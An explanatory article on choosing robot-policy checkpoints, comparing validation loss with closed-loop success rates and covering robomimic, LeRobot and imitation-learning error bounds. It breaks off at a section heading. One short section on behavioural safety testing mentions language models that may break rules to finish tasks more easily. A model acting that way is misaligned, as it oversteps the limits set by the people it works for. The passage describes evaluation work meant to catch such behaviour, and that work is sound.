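# Choosing Model Checkpoints: Offline Measures Versus Observed Behaviour

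## Training checkpoints and the two ways to score them

Checkpoint selection means choosing which saved version of a model to keep after training. Training a neural network means adjusting its weights, the numbers that determine its output, in many thousands of small steps. A checkpoint is a copy of those weights saved at one point during training. Each checkpoint is a complete model, so it can be run and compared with the others. The rule for choosing between them is called the selection rule. Common rules are to keep the last checkpoint, the one with the smallest error on stored data, or the one that performs best when people try it out.

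Training programs save many checkpoints partly so that a long job can resume after a crash instead of starting again. *FailBench* (2026), which compares ways to survive such crashes, describes the usual method. At a set interval of steps, the program writes the weights to a shared file system, along with the state of the optimiser (the procedure that adjusts the weights) and of the random number generator, and it reloads them after a failure. People can also choose among the saved checkpoints later. In *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?*, Cowling (2026) scored 700 intermediate checkpoints, ten from each of 70 training runs. In *RACE*, Kim, Nah and Lee (2026) saved 960, 12 from each of 80 simulated runs.

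Some training programs don't keep every checkpoint. The tool in Lightning AI's *Source code for lightning.pytorch.callbacks.model_checkpoint*, part of a library for training neural networks, by default saves only the checkpoint from the last epoch (one pass through the training data). If the user names a quantity to monitor, such as the error on held-out data, the tool can instead keep the few checkpoints that score best on it. A storage setting like this is already a selection rule, because if the program keeps only the three checkpoints with the lowest error, nobody can later test the deleted ones, even though one of them might have performed better.

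### Stopping early and choosing afterwards

Early stopping uses a measurement taken during training to decide when training ends. Prechelt's *Early Stopping* describes the textbook procedure, which is to hold back part of the data, train on the rest, check the error on the held-back part every few epochs, stop as soon as that error rises, and keep the weights from the previous check. The aim is to stop before the network overfits, meaning that it gets better on its training examples but worse on new ones.

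Real error curves are bumpier than the ones this procedure is designed for. One of Prechelt's curves, from a small network trained on a glass dataset, has 16 local minima before severe overfitting begins at about epoch 400. Stopping shortly after the first deep minimum, at epoch 45, would miss the lowest one, at epoch 205. Training to epoch 400 and then selecting the lowest point would find it, but would take about seven times as long and lower the error by only 1.1%. Prechelt's slower stopping criteria end training only after a larger or longer rise in error, then return the weights with the lowest error so far.

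Researchers can also choose a checkpoint after training has run to the end of its schedule, comparing every saved version, including those from after the error began to rise. This takes more computing and storage than early stopping, but it lets them decide later which measure to use. Early stopping fixes the measure in advance and ends training before it produces later versions that might have scored better on another measure.

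### A robot that copies demonstrations

The choice of measure matters a great deal in imitation learning, which trains a policy to reproduce the actions in recorded demonstrations. A policy is a model that maps an agent's observations to its next action. The simplest form of imitation learning is behaviour cloning, which *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) describes as ordinary supervised learning. Each example pairs a situation with the expert's action in it, and training reduces the difference between the policy's actions and the expert's.

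In Cowling's task, a low-cost robot arm, the SO-101, has to pick up a green ball that lies alongside two red ones and drop it in a basket. The data consist of 225 demonstrations in which a person steered the arm by remote control. Thirty times a second, the system recorded images from two cameras, the positions of the arm's six joints and the operator's commands. Each training example is one such moment, with the operator's next movements as the right answer. Cowling kept 25 demonstrations out of training.

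Those 25 demonstrations make an inexpensive score possible. One loads a checkpoint, feeds it the recorded observations and measures how far its answers lie from what the demonstrator did. For $N$ held-out demonstrations, where demonstration $j$ lasts $T_j$ time steps, the average error of a policy $\pi$ is

$$E(\pi) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\left[\frac{1}{T_j}\sum_{t=1}^{T_j}\ell\big(\pi(o_t^{(j)}),\,a_t^{(j)}\big)\right]$$

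Here $o_t^{(j)}$ is the recorded observation at step $t$, $a_t^{(j)}$ is the demonstrated action, and $\ell$ is the error at that step. Kim and colleagues give the same formula with a minus sign added so that higher is better. The formula averages within each demonstration first, so a slow demonstration counts no more than a quick one.

The choice of $\ell$ produces two scores that are easy to confuse. For validation loss, $\ell$ is the training objective, and for action error it is the distance between the policy's action and the demonstrated action. Cowling computes action error as the average absolute difference across the six joints, over all the steps that the arm would execute before the policy plans again. If a policy's training objective is already a distance between actions, the two scores are nearly the same. Many current robot policies instead use diffusion, in which training adds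 noise to demonstrated actions and the network learns to remove it. Their loss measures how well the network removes noise at every noise level, rather than the quality of the action that the policy finally outputs.

Validation loss and action error are both offline proxies. Evaluators compute them without running the policy in its target setting and use them to stand in for its behaviour there.

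### Letting the policy act

The alternative is to put the checkpoint on the robot. A rollout is one complete run in which the policy acts and its own actions shape what it observes next. In Cowling's trials the arm began at rest, the ball lay at one of ten standard positions, and the policy had 30 seconds. The quantity of interest is the closed-loop success rate, the probability that a rollout reaches a success state within the time limit:

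$$J(\pi) = \Pr\big[\,s_t \in S_{\text{success}} \ \text{for some } t \le T\,\big]$$

Here $s_t$ is the state of the world at step $t$, $S_{\text{success}}$ is the set of states that count as success (the ball is in the basket), and $T$ is the time limit. The probability is taken over starting positions and any randomness in the policy. Experimenters can't determine $J$ from the weights alone, so they estimate it by the share of rollouts that succeed. With ten rollouts, Cowling's usual number per checkpoint, the estimate is uncertain by about 15 percentage points either way.

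Open-loop scoring tests a policy on recorded situations, and closed-loop scoring tests it as it acts and its actions affect what happens next. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey of self-driving research, explains that an open-loop score covers the states that the expert reached, while a closed-loop score covers those that the policy itself brings about. Roboticists also use "open-loop" to describe a robot that carries out a whole series of actions without re-planning, as Park and Levine (2026) do in *Behavioral Cloning Mystery*. This second sense refers to a method of control, and a robot controlled this way still gets a closed-loop score whenever it runs the task.

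Offline scoring takes far less time and effort than scoring observed behaviour. On one workstation graphics card, it took Cowling about three minutes per checkpoint for the fastest policy and just under an hour for the slowest. It needs no supervision and can't damage equipment. Its main drawback is that it requires held-out demonstrations, a ninth of Cowling's collection, which someone had to record and the policy could not learn from. The same demonstrations can be used to score every checkpoint.

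Rollouts need a robot and usually a person to set up the scene before each one. *From Rollout to Reset* (2026) notes that rigorous protocols also still rely on human raters to judge the outcome. Zhou, Atreya and colleagues (2025) point out in *AutoEval* that evaluating OpenVLA, a general-purpose robot model, took more than 2,500 rollouts and over 100 hours of human labour. They estimate that thoroughly evaluating a single checkpoint of such a model can take several days. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of the field, also counts items that a simple tally of trials leaves out, such as human takeovers, tool changes and maintenance.

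A well-organised laboratory can run trials faster. *RoboDojo* (2026) reports 180 physical trials in 202 minutes, including resets, or about 11 minutes for every ten. Kim and colleagues ran 900 rollouts for each of two kinds of policy (ten checkpoints, three tasks, 30 rollouts each). Even at *RoboDojo*'s pace, each set of 900 would take one robot nearly 17 hours.

Testing checkpoints on a real robot is also physically risky, because a bad policy, such as an undertrained checkpoint, can drive the arm into the table. Zhou and colleagues confine the arm to a bounded workspace so that poor policies do not damage the robot or the scene. Kim and colleagues give safety as one reason not to run every checkpoint on real hardware.

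### Why validation loss is the usual choice

This dilemma doesn't arise in most supervised learning, because the offline score is also a good one. For example, if a network that sorts photographs of skin lesions is tested on held-out photographs from the same clinics as the future ones, its error on them is a fair estimate of its error in use. Prechelt states that validation error is an unbiased estimate of a network's actual performance when the data are representative. Hugging Face's *Is using a validation set useful for end-to-end learning in robotics?* (2024) gives the same reason for the standard practice of using a validation metric to select checkpoints or decide when to stop training.

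The practice assumes that the situations the model encounters in use match the held-out data, and that the loss measures what the user wants. Both assumptions are reasonable for the skin classifier, because its answer to one photograph doesn't affect the next photograph, and the clinic wants correct answers.

The first assumption is less secure for a policy that acts, because its outputs change its inputs. Suppose the gripper stops a centimetre short of the ball. The next camera image shows it there, which may resemble nothing in the demonstrations, and the next action starts from that position, so small errors can compound. The held-out data do not capture this effect because every recorded observation follows from the operator's actions, not the policy's.

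The second assumption fails because the user wants the ball in the basket, while the loss measures resemblance to one operator's movements. If the operator approached from the right, an approach from the left counts as a large error even when either would work. A slip of a few millimetres as the gripper closes can lose the ball, yet it counts as a small error. Hugging Face reports that robotics practitioners have no clear consensus on how much guidance validation loss still gives under these conditions.

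### Measuring how well a proxy chooses

A hypothetical example shows how to judge a proxy. A training run saves five checkpoints, and an evaluator scores each one offline and then runs it for 20 rollouts.

| Checkpoint | Training steps | Validation loss | Action error (degrees) | Successes in 20 rollouts | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20,000 | 0.90 | 5.2 | 2 | 10% |
| B | 40,000 | 0.60 | 5.0 | 8 | 40% |
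| C | 60,000 | 0.40 | 5.6 | 10 | 50% |
| D | 80,000 | 0.42 | 4.8 | 17 | 85% |
| E | 100,000 | 0.47 | 5.4 | 9 | 45% |

The lowest-loss rule selects C, the last-saved rule selects E, and the highest-success rule selects D. Selection regret is the success rate of the best available checkpoint minus that of the selected checkpoint. It is 35 percentage points for C and 40 for E. To make easy and hard tasks comparable, Kim and colleagues also divide regret by the gap between the best and worst checkpoints, here 75 points, which gives 0.47 for C and 0.53 for E.

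Rank correlation looks at the whole ordering. The usual version, Spearman's rho, runs from −1 for a reversed order to +1 for an identical one. When there are no ties,

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where $n$ is the number of checkpoints and $d_i$ is the difference between checkpoint $i$'s two ranks. From best to worst, validation loss orders the five as C, D, E, B, A, and success orders them as D, C, E, B, A. Only C and D change places, by one rank each, so the squared differences add up to 2 and rho is 1 − 12/120, or 0.9.

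Although a correlation of 0.9 is high, anyone who relied on it here to choose a checkpoint would give up 35 points of success. Rho depends only on the order of the checkpoints. Swapping C and D lowers it no more than swapping C and E would, even though C and E differ by one success in 20 rollouts and may not really differ at all. Much of the agreement also comes from A and B, early checkpoints that few people would have kept. Without them, rho drops to 0.5. Kim and colleagues warn of the same problem in real training curves, where a score can follow the early improvement but miss a later peak or decline.

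Action error, by contrast, orders the checkpoints in the table D, B, A, E, C. Its rho is only 0.1, but it ranks the best checkpoint, D, first, so its regret is zero. One such success is weak evidence, since a random ordering of five checkpoints would put D first one time in five. A study of a proxy therefore needs many runs and should report regret alongside correlation.

Published correlations can also differ in sign. Kim and colleagues reverse the error scores before comparing them with success, so a good proxy has a correlation near +1. Cowling uses the raw error, so a good proxy has a correlation near −1.

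### The same choice in safety testing

In a behavioural safety evaluation, evaluators place a model in situations where it could do harm and record what it does. For example, they might give a language model access to a company's files and a task that is easier to finish by breaking a rule, then read the log of its actions.

Developers who fine-tune language models also end up with a series of checkpoints. Running each one through long scenarios several times takes computing time and someone to judge the results. Measuring the loss on stored conversations, or scoring answers to a fixed set of written questions, takes far less of both, but it relies on the same assumptions that cause trouble on the robot. The stored text may contain nothing like the situation in which the harm would occur, and a model with a low loss produces output that resembles the reference answers but may still be unsafe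 to deploy.

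## How the selection rule changes the policy that is kept

Robot researchers use different rules for choosing a checkpoint, and in some experiments the choice of rule determined whether the robot could do its task at all. Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Fine-Grained Bimanual Manipulation with Low-Cost Hardware*, introduced ACT (Action Chunking with Transformers), a policy that predicts a sequence of upcoming actions instead of one at a time. They trained it on 50 demonstrations for most tasks, such as using two arms to slot a battery into a remote control, and tested the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss. The battery policy succeeded in 96% of its 25 trials, so this rule can select a policy that works well, though another saved checkpoint might have worked better.

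*ACT Tuning Tips*, a short, informal guide linked from the ACT code, gives looser advice than the paper. It recommends training long after the loss has levelled off and trying multiple checkpoints. Anyone who does this and keeps the checkpoint that does best on the robot is selecting by success rate rather than loss.

### What robomimic found in simulation

Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation*, measured how much success the lowest-loss rule gives up. Their study, and the software they released with it, go by the name robomimic. They collected human demonstrations of five simulated tasks:

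- **Lift:** pick up a cube.
- **Can:** move a drink can from one bin to another.
- **Square:** fit a square nut over a rod.
- **Transport:** use two arms to take a hammer out of a closed container, hand it over and put it in a bin.
- **Tool Hang:** assemble a stand and hang a wrench on it.

Experienced operators demonstrated all five tasks. For every task except Tool Hang, there was also a second dataset from six operators of mixed skill.

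The researchers trained each policy three times from different random seeds. Policies that received the exact positions of objects trained for 2,000 epochs, with 50 rollouts every 50 epochs, for a total of 40 scored checkpoints and 2,000 rollouts per training run. Because every scored checkpoint had a success rate, the researchers could work out afterwards which one each selection rule would have kept.

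Mandlekar and colleagues held out a tenth of the demonstrations and tested the two usual rules, which are to keep the checkpoint with the lowest held-out loss or to keep the last one. In simulation, the selected policies performed 10% to 100% worse than the best checkpoint from the same run. These are relative drops, so a 100% drop means that the selected policy never succeeded. Later accounts often change the result slightly. Hugging Face gives the range as 50% to 100%, and Cowling repeats that range and describes the drop as happening "on the robot", although the comparison took place entirely in simulation.

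One possible explanation was that the held-out set was too small to give a reliable loss. The team tested this by holding out 30% of the demonstrations instead of 10%, using BC-RNN, a form of behaviour cloning whose network remembers earlier observations. On Square, the best checkpoints succeeded 80.7% of the time on average and the lowest-loss checkpoints 2.7%. On Transport, the figures were 64.0% and 0.7%, the latter being one success in 150 rollouts (50 for each of three seeds).

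The selection regret was therefore 78 percentage points on Square and 63 on Transport. Picking the highest of many noisy scores slightly inflates the best checkpoint's score, but this can't explain a gap between 121 successes and four. The larger held-out set also left less data for training. With 10% held out, the best BC-RNN checkpoints had reached 84.0% success on Square and 71.3% on Transport. Holding out more data may therefore have made the best available policy slightly worse without making it easier to find, although the Transport difference is close to the normal variation between seeds.

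The lowest-loss rule did so badly because validation loss reached its minimum between epochs 100 and 300, while success peaked much later. In many runs the success rate increased even as the loss rose substantially. Early stopping would have ended such runs before they produced their best policies.

Keeping the last checkpoint makes the result depend on when training happened to stop, because success rates swung widely between evaluations, even late in training. The swings were largest on the harder tasks, but image-based policies also showed them on Lift and Can. Mandlekar and colleagues attribute them to the mismatch between the training objective and task success. Some of the variation must also be sampling noise, since 50 rollouts of a policy that succeeds half the time give a standard error of about seven percentage points.

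On a physical arm, the same researchers kept the last checkpoint because real trials take so long. In 30 rollouts per task, it succeeded 96.7% of the time on Lift, 73.3% on Can and 3.3% on Tool Hang. In simulation, the best camera-based checkpoints had reached 100%, 98% and 67.3%. Both the selection rule and the setting differed, so we can't tell how much of the drop came from keeping the last checkpoint.

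### A smaller test with newer policies

Hugging Face's 2024 article also reports an experiment, again in simulation. It used LeRobot, the company's open-source library for robot learning, to train two policies:

- **PushT:** a policy that generates its actions by diffusion learned from 206 demonstrations to push a T-shaped block onto a target.
- **Transfer Cube:** ACT learned from 50 demonstrations to pick up a cube with one arm and pass it to the other.

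Each policy trained for 100,000 steps from three seeds, with a test of 50 rollouts every 10,000 steps. Those tests were noisy, so the experimenters ran selected checkpoints again for 500 rollouts. The article gives most of the later results as percentage changes from the earliest checkpoint in each comparison. Here they are as plain values, averaged over the three seeds:

| Task and policy | Training steps | Validation loss | Success rate |
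|---|---|---|---|
| PushT, diffusion | 20,000 | 0.041 | 40.5% |
| PushT, diffusion | 50,000 | 0.097 | 62.8% |
| PushT, diffusion | 90,000 | 0.056 | 50.9% |
| Transfer Cube, ACT | 30,000 | 0.229 | 53.3% |
| Transfer Cube, ACT | 70,000 | 0.224 | 60.2% |
| Transfer Cube, ACT | 100,000 | 0.224 | 62.2% |

Of the three PushT checkpoints, the one at 20,000 steps has the lowest loss, but its success rate is 22 points below that of the best checkpoint. The latest of the three is 12 points below the best. Across the whole run, the loss was lowest even earlier, at the first saved checkpoint.

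The lowest-loss rule reduced success much less on Transfer Cube. The two later checkpoints have almost identical losses, and the one with the slightly lower loss has a success rate only two percentage points lower, about the standard error for 500 rollouts. The loss was still little help in deciding how long to train, because it fell by just 2% while success rose by nine points. Someone who stopped at 30,000 steps because the curve was nearly flat would have kept a noticeably worse policy.

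The experimenters also measured action error, this time as an average squared difference. On PushT they compared checkpoints at 40,000 steps, 60,000 steps and a later point that the article gives as 80,000 in one place and 90,000 in another. The success rates were 61.1%, 62.7% and 50.2%, respectively. Action error was lowest at 40,000 steps, so using it to choose among these three would have given a success rate less than two points below the best. Hugging Face nevertheless advises against relying on action error, because it differed as much between seeds as between checkpoints.

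Cowling's 70 training runs show a similar difference between policies. For ACT, held-out loss fell by a few percent early in training and then stayed flat. For Diffusion Policy and for SmolVLA, a pretrained model that takes images and a written instruction, average loss was lowest at the first of ten saved checkpoints, whatever the amount of training data. For these two, the lowest-loss rule would have kept a policy only a tenth of the way through training. Cowling ran only the final checkpoints on the robot, so the effect of that choice on real successes is unknown.

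The robomimic results suggest that validation loss isn't safe for every policy trained without diffusion or similar methods. The lowest-loss rule failed badly on BC-RNN, which doesn't use diffusion. The Transfer Cube result is weak evidence for a general rule because it covers only one task and one policy.

Choosing a different checkpoint can change what a robot can do, as well as how often it succeeds. Hugging Face describes training a physical robot, Reachy2, to put a cup on a rack, hand an apple to a person and turn back to where it started. After 20,000 training steps it could grasp the cup but not place it. By 30,000 it could place the cup but didn't pick up the apple, and by 50,000 it could hand the apple over but didn't turn back. Hugging Face gives no success counts for these stages, but they show why it recommends watching a few checkpoints and stopping when the robot no longer improves.

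### Which checkpoint a published success rate describes

Researchers also have to decide which checkpoint's success rate to publish. Three conventions are common, and they mean different things to a reader who must deploy a single model.

Mandlekar and colleagues report the best checkpoint from each run. Their results describe the best policy that training produced, but a reader can find that policy only by testing every checkpoint. A laboratory with a good simulator can do this. *A Change of Frame Makes the Capture Point Proprioceptive* (2026), a study of a humanoid robot that balances on one leg, describes running every checkpoint through a simulated benchmark and putting the best one on the real robot. That checkpoint was neither the last nor the one with the highest training reward. For a reader without a simulator, the best-checkpoint result is best treated as a slightly inflated upper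 limit on the performance to expect.

Reporting the **last checkpoint** shows what readers would get if they trained the same way for the same number of steps without testing along the way. *Best Policy Tracking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this as a common default in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from rewards, even though the final policy may not be the best. In one setting in *Disagreement-Regularized Imitation Learning for Image-Based Continuous Control with Gaussian and Beta Policies* (2026), the average score fell from 802 at the best checkpoint to 218 at the last. A single final checkpoint can also make a good training method look poor if the run ends at a low point.

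The third convention is to **average the last several checkpoints**. The paper that introduced Diffusion Policy, *Diffusion Policy* (2023), gives two figures for most of its simulated tasks: the success rate of the best checkpoint and the average over the last ten, which were saved 50 epochs apart. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *BiGym 2.0*, a benchmark of simulated household tasks for a humanoid robot, use the average of the last five as their main score and list the best checkpoints in an appendix. Some of their results show how much the convention matters:

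| Task | Method | Best checkpoint | Average of last checkpoints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transport, demonstrators of mixed skill | BC-RNN | 62% | 20% |
| Transport, demonstrators of mixed skill | Diffusion Policy (transformer version) | 62% | 35% |
| Moving a plate | ACT | 70.0% | 60.1% |
| Moving a plate | Diffusion Policy | 67.3% | 61.7% |
| Closing a dishwasher | DEAS | 97.0% | 27.2% |

The Transport figures come from *Diffusion Policy* and the others from Zhang and colleagues. All are averages over three training runs. A bug reduced the starting positions on Transport from the intended 50 to 22, so those rates are less precise than they look.

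On Transport, the two methods tie at their best checkpoints, but Diffusion Policy is 15 points ahead on the late average. On the plate task, ACT leads on one measure and Diffusion Policy on the other, both by less than three points. The largest gap between best checkpoint and late average is for DEAS, a reinforcement learning method that learns from stored demonstrations. It almost always closed the dishwasher at its best checkpoint, then got much worse as training continued. Averaged over nine tasks, the gap ranged from 5.5 points for Diffusion Policy to 13.6 for DEAS.

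A late average estimates the success rate of a late checkpoint chosen without testing. Zhang and colleagues prefer it because they can fix the rule before seeing any results, but it doesn't describe any single policy. An average of 50% could come from five checkpoints that each succeed half the time, or from a run that swings between 20% and 80%. In the second case, a few trials before deployment could help readers pick a much better checkpoint. Readers who have to choose one model therefore need the individual success rates, or at least the best rate alongside the average.

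Researchers who test every checkpoint in simulation often use a simpler selection rule on hardware. *Diffusion Policy* used the last checkpoint of its own method on the real robot. The paper notes that success with an older method, implicit behavioural cloning, oscillated so much during training that that method's developers evaluated every checkpoint and reported the best, which is much harder to do on hardware.

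### What training software saves by default

The robomimic software's default settings follow the study's findings. According to robomimic's *Logging and Viewing Training Results*, the program saves a checkpoint every 50 epochs and also saves the one with the highest success rate, measured over 50 rollouts per evaluation. An option to save the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss is off by default. The automatic rollouts require a simulator, so a user who has only recordings from a real robot is left by default with the checkpoints saved at regular intervals.

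LeRobot lets the user choose which checkpoint to keep. It saves checkpoints at a fixed interval. In Cowling's runs with version 0.6.2, this was every 10,000 steps for ACT and Diffusion Policy and every 2,000 for SmolVLA. The standard training command in Hugging Face's *ACT (Action Chunking with Transformers)*, the library's guide to that policy, doesn't hold out validation data or set a selection rule. A user who takes the newest checkpoint is following the last-checkpoint rule, perhaps without having thought about it.

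In December 2025, LeRobot contributor NotNANtoN (2025) proposed adding an optional validation split, early stopping based on validation loss or success, and a setting that deletes all but the most recent checkpoints. In the PushT runs, keeping only the last three checkpoints would have deleted the ones from 50,000 and 60,000 steps, which had the highest success rates in the 500-rollout tests.

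## Why low prediction error can go with failure

A checkpoint can predict a demonstrator's actions closely and still fail at the task, as robomimic's lowest-loss checkpoints did. Several mechanisms can cause this, and more than one can affect the same robot. A better offline score would account for some of them, but others appear only when the policy acts.

### Small errors that compound

Ross and Bagnell (2010) proved in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* that the harm from a fixed rate of mistakes can grow with the square of the task's length, which is the classic result on compounding error. Suppose a task lasts $T$ steps and each step has a penalty between 0 (fine) and 1 (as bad as possible). Let $e$ be the average probability per step that the policy picks a different action from the demonstrator in the situations the demonstrator reaches. An evaluator can estimate $e$ from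 held-out demonstrations.

Now imagine running the policy and the demonstrator side by side from the same start. Until they first choose different actions, they are in the same situation and incur the same costs. The chance that they differ at some point is at most the sum of the chances at each step, which is $Te$. After that, the policy may be somewhere the demonstrator never went, and in the worst case it incurs the full cost at every step, for a total of $T$. Multiplying the two gives the bound

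$$C(\pi) \le C(\pi^*) + T^2 e$$

where $C$ is the expected total cost, $\pi$ is the policy and $\pi^*$ is the demonstrator.

Take $e = 0.01$ and $T = 100$. On recorded data, the policy makes one wrong choice per 100 steps. The bound allows a cost of up to 100, which is every step, so it guarantees nothing. The actual cost depends on what a mistake does:

- If each mistake spoils one step and the policy then carries on as before, the average cost is 1.
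- If mistakes are independent and the first one ruins the rest of the run, the chance of a clean run is 0.99^100, or about 37%. The average cost is also about 37, by coincidence.

The squared growth is easier to see at a lower error rate. If $e$ is 0.0001 and mistakes are permanent, a 100-step run loses half a step on average and a 200-step run loses two.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, point out that the bound is tight, meaning that some tasks incur a cost of this order. They also give a better bound for tasks that allow recovery. If the demonstrator could repair any single mistake at an extra cost of at most $u$, the policy's extra cost is at most $uTe$. With $u = 3$, the bound in the example above falls from 100 to 3.

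However, $e$ must now be the error rate in the situations that the policy itself reaches. Stored demonstrations alone can't supply this rate. To measure it, someone must run the policy and ask the demonstrator what they would have done at each point. DAgger, the training method that Ross and colleagues propose, does this repeatedly and adds the answers to the training data.

A robot trial usually either succeeds or fails as a whole, so a mistake can at most make that one run fail. By the same argument, the success rate then falls by at most $Te$. This bound is milder but still demanding. At 30 decisions a second, a ten-second task has 300 steps, so guaranteeing a loss of no more than ten percentage points requires an error rate of about one in 3,000.

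#### When log loss does control performance

An average error rate also leaves out how the mistakes are distributed across runs. An error rate of 1% could mean that every 100-step run contains one wrong choice, or that one run in 100 is wrong at every step. If a single mistake makes a run fail, the failure rate is 100% in the first case and 1% in the second.

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, get a better guarantee by considering whole runs. They use log loss, the standard loss for training language models, which for one demonstration is

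$$L = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \frac{1}{\pi(a_t \mid o_t)}$$

Here $\pi(a_t \mid o_t)$ is the probability that the policy gives to the demonstrator's action. Adding logarithms corresponds to multiplying probabilities, so $\exp(-L)$ is the probability that the policy would choose every action in that demonstration. If the demonstrator always acts the same way in the same situation and always succeeds, one of the paper's inequalities implies that the policy's success rate is at least the average of $\exp(-L)$. For example, a policy that gives the right action a probability of 99% at each of 100 steps succeeds at least about 37% of the time, and one that gives it 99.9% succeeds at least 90% of the time.

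A sufficiently low log loss therefore guarantees good closed-loop performance. Ranking checkpoints by log loss may still put them in the wrong order, because the guarantee is only a minimum success rate. A checkpoint guaranteed to succeed at least 82% of the time could succeed more often than one guaranteed to succeed at least 90% of the time.

Foster and colleagues also prove that, with $n$ demonstrations, the gap between the demonstrator's success rate and the policy's shrinks in proportion to $1/n$, regardless of the task's length. The proof assumes that the demonstrator is deterministic, that the set of possible policies includes the demonstrator's own, and that the policy uses the same network at every time step. If the demonstrator's choices vary, as people's do, the gap may shrink only in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, so halving it takes four times as many demonstrations.

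In their experiments, longer tasks did not make imitation worse on Walker2d, a simulated two-legged walker, or on the Atari game BeamRider.

#### Continuous actions

The bounds based on matching actions exactly are of little use for most robot arms. If a policy turns a joint by 10.03 degrees where the operator turned it by 10, that counts as an error, so the policy's error rate can be close to 100% even when its movements are excellent. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) show in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* that the chance of an exact match can remain zero even when training on $n$ demonstrations reduces the distance between the learned and correct actions to about $1/n$.

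An evaluator must therefore measure distance, and a small distance gives a much weaker guarantee. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that the closed-loop error can exceed the error on demonstrations by a factor that grows at least as fast as $1.05^T$, up to a cap, where $T$ is the number of steps. For 100 steps, $1.05^T$ is about 131. The result holds even when the demonstrator is smooth and deterministic and the physical system damps disturbances by itself.

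A simplified version of their construction shows why. Let $x$ be the robot's deviation from the correct path, and suppose that at each step

$$x_{t+1} = \pm 1.05\,x_t + u_t$$

where $u_t$ is the robot's correction. The sign is fixed, but the learner doesn't know which it is. The demonstrator stays exactly on the path, so the demonstrations contain no corrections to learn from. Near the path, a smooth policy applies a correction of roughly $kx$ for some number $k$. If the sign is positive, the deviation shrinks only when $k$ is below −0.05, and if it is negative, only when $k$ is above 0.05. No $k$ works for both. In at least one of the two systems, a deviation of one millimetre grows to 131 millimetres or more in 100 steps.

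Simchowitz and colleagues also trained policies on a simulated system of this difficult kind. Over one behaviour cloning run, performance in rollouts worsened while validation loss fell, so the lowest-loss rule would have favoured the worst checkpoints. Even random actions did better than the trained policies, because the system settled down unless something kept pushing it the wrong way.

Some popular techniques avoid the lower bound. With action chunking, the policy executes several actions before taking a new observation, so deviations have fewer chances to feed back into it. Diffusion policies add randomness that varies with the situation, and they also did better in the experiment. More varied demonstrations help too, because a learner can infer how to correct deviations if the data contain some. But if the physical system itself is unstable, no method that learns only from demonstrations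 avoids exponential error in the worst case.

The results differ because they measure different errors and make different assumptions:

| Result | Error measure | Main assumptions | Worst-case growth with task length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ross and Bagnell | Chance of a different action in the demonstrator's situations | None about recovery | $T^2e$ |
| Ross and colleagues | Chance of a different action in the policy's own situations | Repairing a mistake costs at most $u$ | $uTe$ |
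| Foster and colleagues | Log loss over whole demonstrations | A deterministic demonstrator that the policy can match; one network for all steps | None, if each run has one outcome |
| Simchowitz and colleagues | Distance between continuous actions | Unknown dynamics; a smooth policy with simple noise; narrow data | Exponential, up to a cap |

Most of the robot policies discussed so far output continuous actions and are trained with a distance or denoising loss, so the log-loss guarantee doesn't apply directly to their validation curves. The exponential result is a worst case, so a particular robot arm won't necessarily fail. Foster and colleagues found no penalty for longer tasks in Walker2d, which also has continuous actions.

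### A loss that doesn't score the final action

For diffusion policies and the closely related flow-matching policies, validation loss can mislead even before the robot moves. Pan, Anantharaman and colleagues (2025), in *Much Ado About Noising*, set out how a flow-matching policy works. Training mixes a demonstrated action $a$ with random noise $z$:

$$x_s = s\,a + (1-s)\,z$$

The mixture is pure noise at $s = 0$ and the clean action at $s = 1$. The network receives the mixture and the robot's observation, and learns to predict the direction from noise to action, $a - z$. The loss is the squared error of this prediction, averaged over all values of $s$. To act, the policy starts from fresh noise and takes small steps in the predicted direction (nine in this study), and the robot executes only the final result.

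The loss heavily weights small errors when the mixture is nearly clean. If the network's implied estimate of the action is wrong by $d$, its direction is wrong by $d/(1-s)$. At $s = 0.98$, the squared error in the direction is therefore 2,500 times $d^2$.

A hypothetical example shows how this can make loss and action error move in opposite directions. In a held-out situation, the operator's action is 0.50 on the policy's internal scale. An early checkpoint's predictions centre on 0.20 with a standard deviation of 0.30, and it uses the mixture it receives to refine its estimate. A later checkpoint has memorised a similar training situation in which the action was 0.40, and it pulls every mixture towards that value.

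| | Early checkpoint | Memorising checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Loss at pure noise ($s = 0$) | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| Loss halfway ($s = 0.5$) | 0.33 | 0.04 |
| Loss when nearly clean ($s = 0.98$) | 1.04 | 25 |
| Average error of the executed action | 0.35 | 0.10 |

At $s = 0.98$, the input is almost the correct action. The early checkpoint leaves it nearly unchanged, while the memorising one moves it back to 0.40. These nearly clean mixtures dominate the average, so the memorising checkpoint has the higher loss. On the robot, however, the chain starts from pure noise, which contains no information about the correct action, so the memorised action is the better guess.

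Cowling gives essentially this explanation for policies whose held-out loss rose while their action error fell. Research on image generators supports the first half of it. *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize* (2025) reports that when diffusion models were trained on photographs of faces, held-out loss eventually rose while training loss kept falling. The rise began later with more training images. With 32,768 images, the two losses were still close after 11 million steps. In *Bigger Isn't Always Memorizing* (2025), the two losses separated at about the time the models began to copy training images.

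Stopping training when held-out loss rises makes sense for an image generator, because its users want new pictures and copying training images is a failure. A robot, however, can often succeed by repeating a movement that worked before. *Demystifying Diffusion Policies* (2025) argues that diffusion policies do roughly this, by finding the training image most like the current one and recalling the matching actions. When the researchers showed a trained policy pictures of cats and dogs, it still produced an action sequence from its training data. They also built a lightweight alternative to diffusion, a policy that explicitly looks up stored actions.

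The cat and dog test shows that a policy can fall back on memorised actions, but not how much it relies on them in ordinary use. Besides memorisation, the loss and the final action differ in the inputs the network receives. In training, these are mixtures made from real actions, but during generation the network's own earlier steps determine its next input. *Biased Generalization in Diffusion Models* (2026) notes that most of the generation path lies outside the regions around the training samples where the network received its training signal. Errors can therefore build up while the network generates a single action, much as they do across the steps of a task.

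### More than one right action

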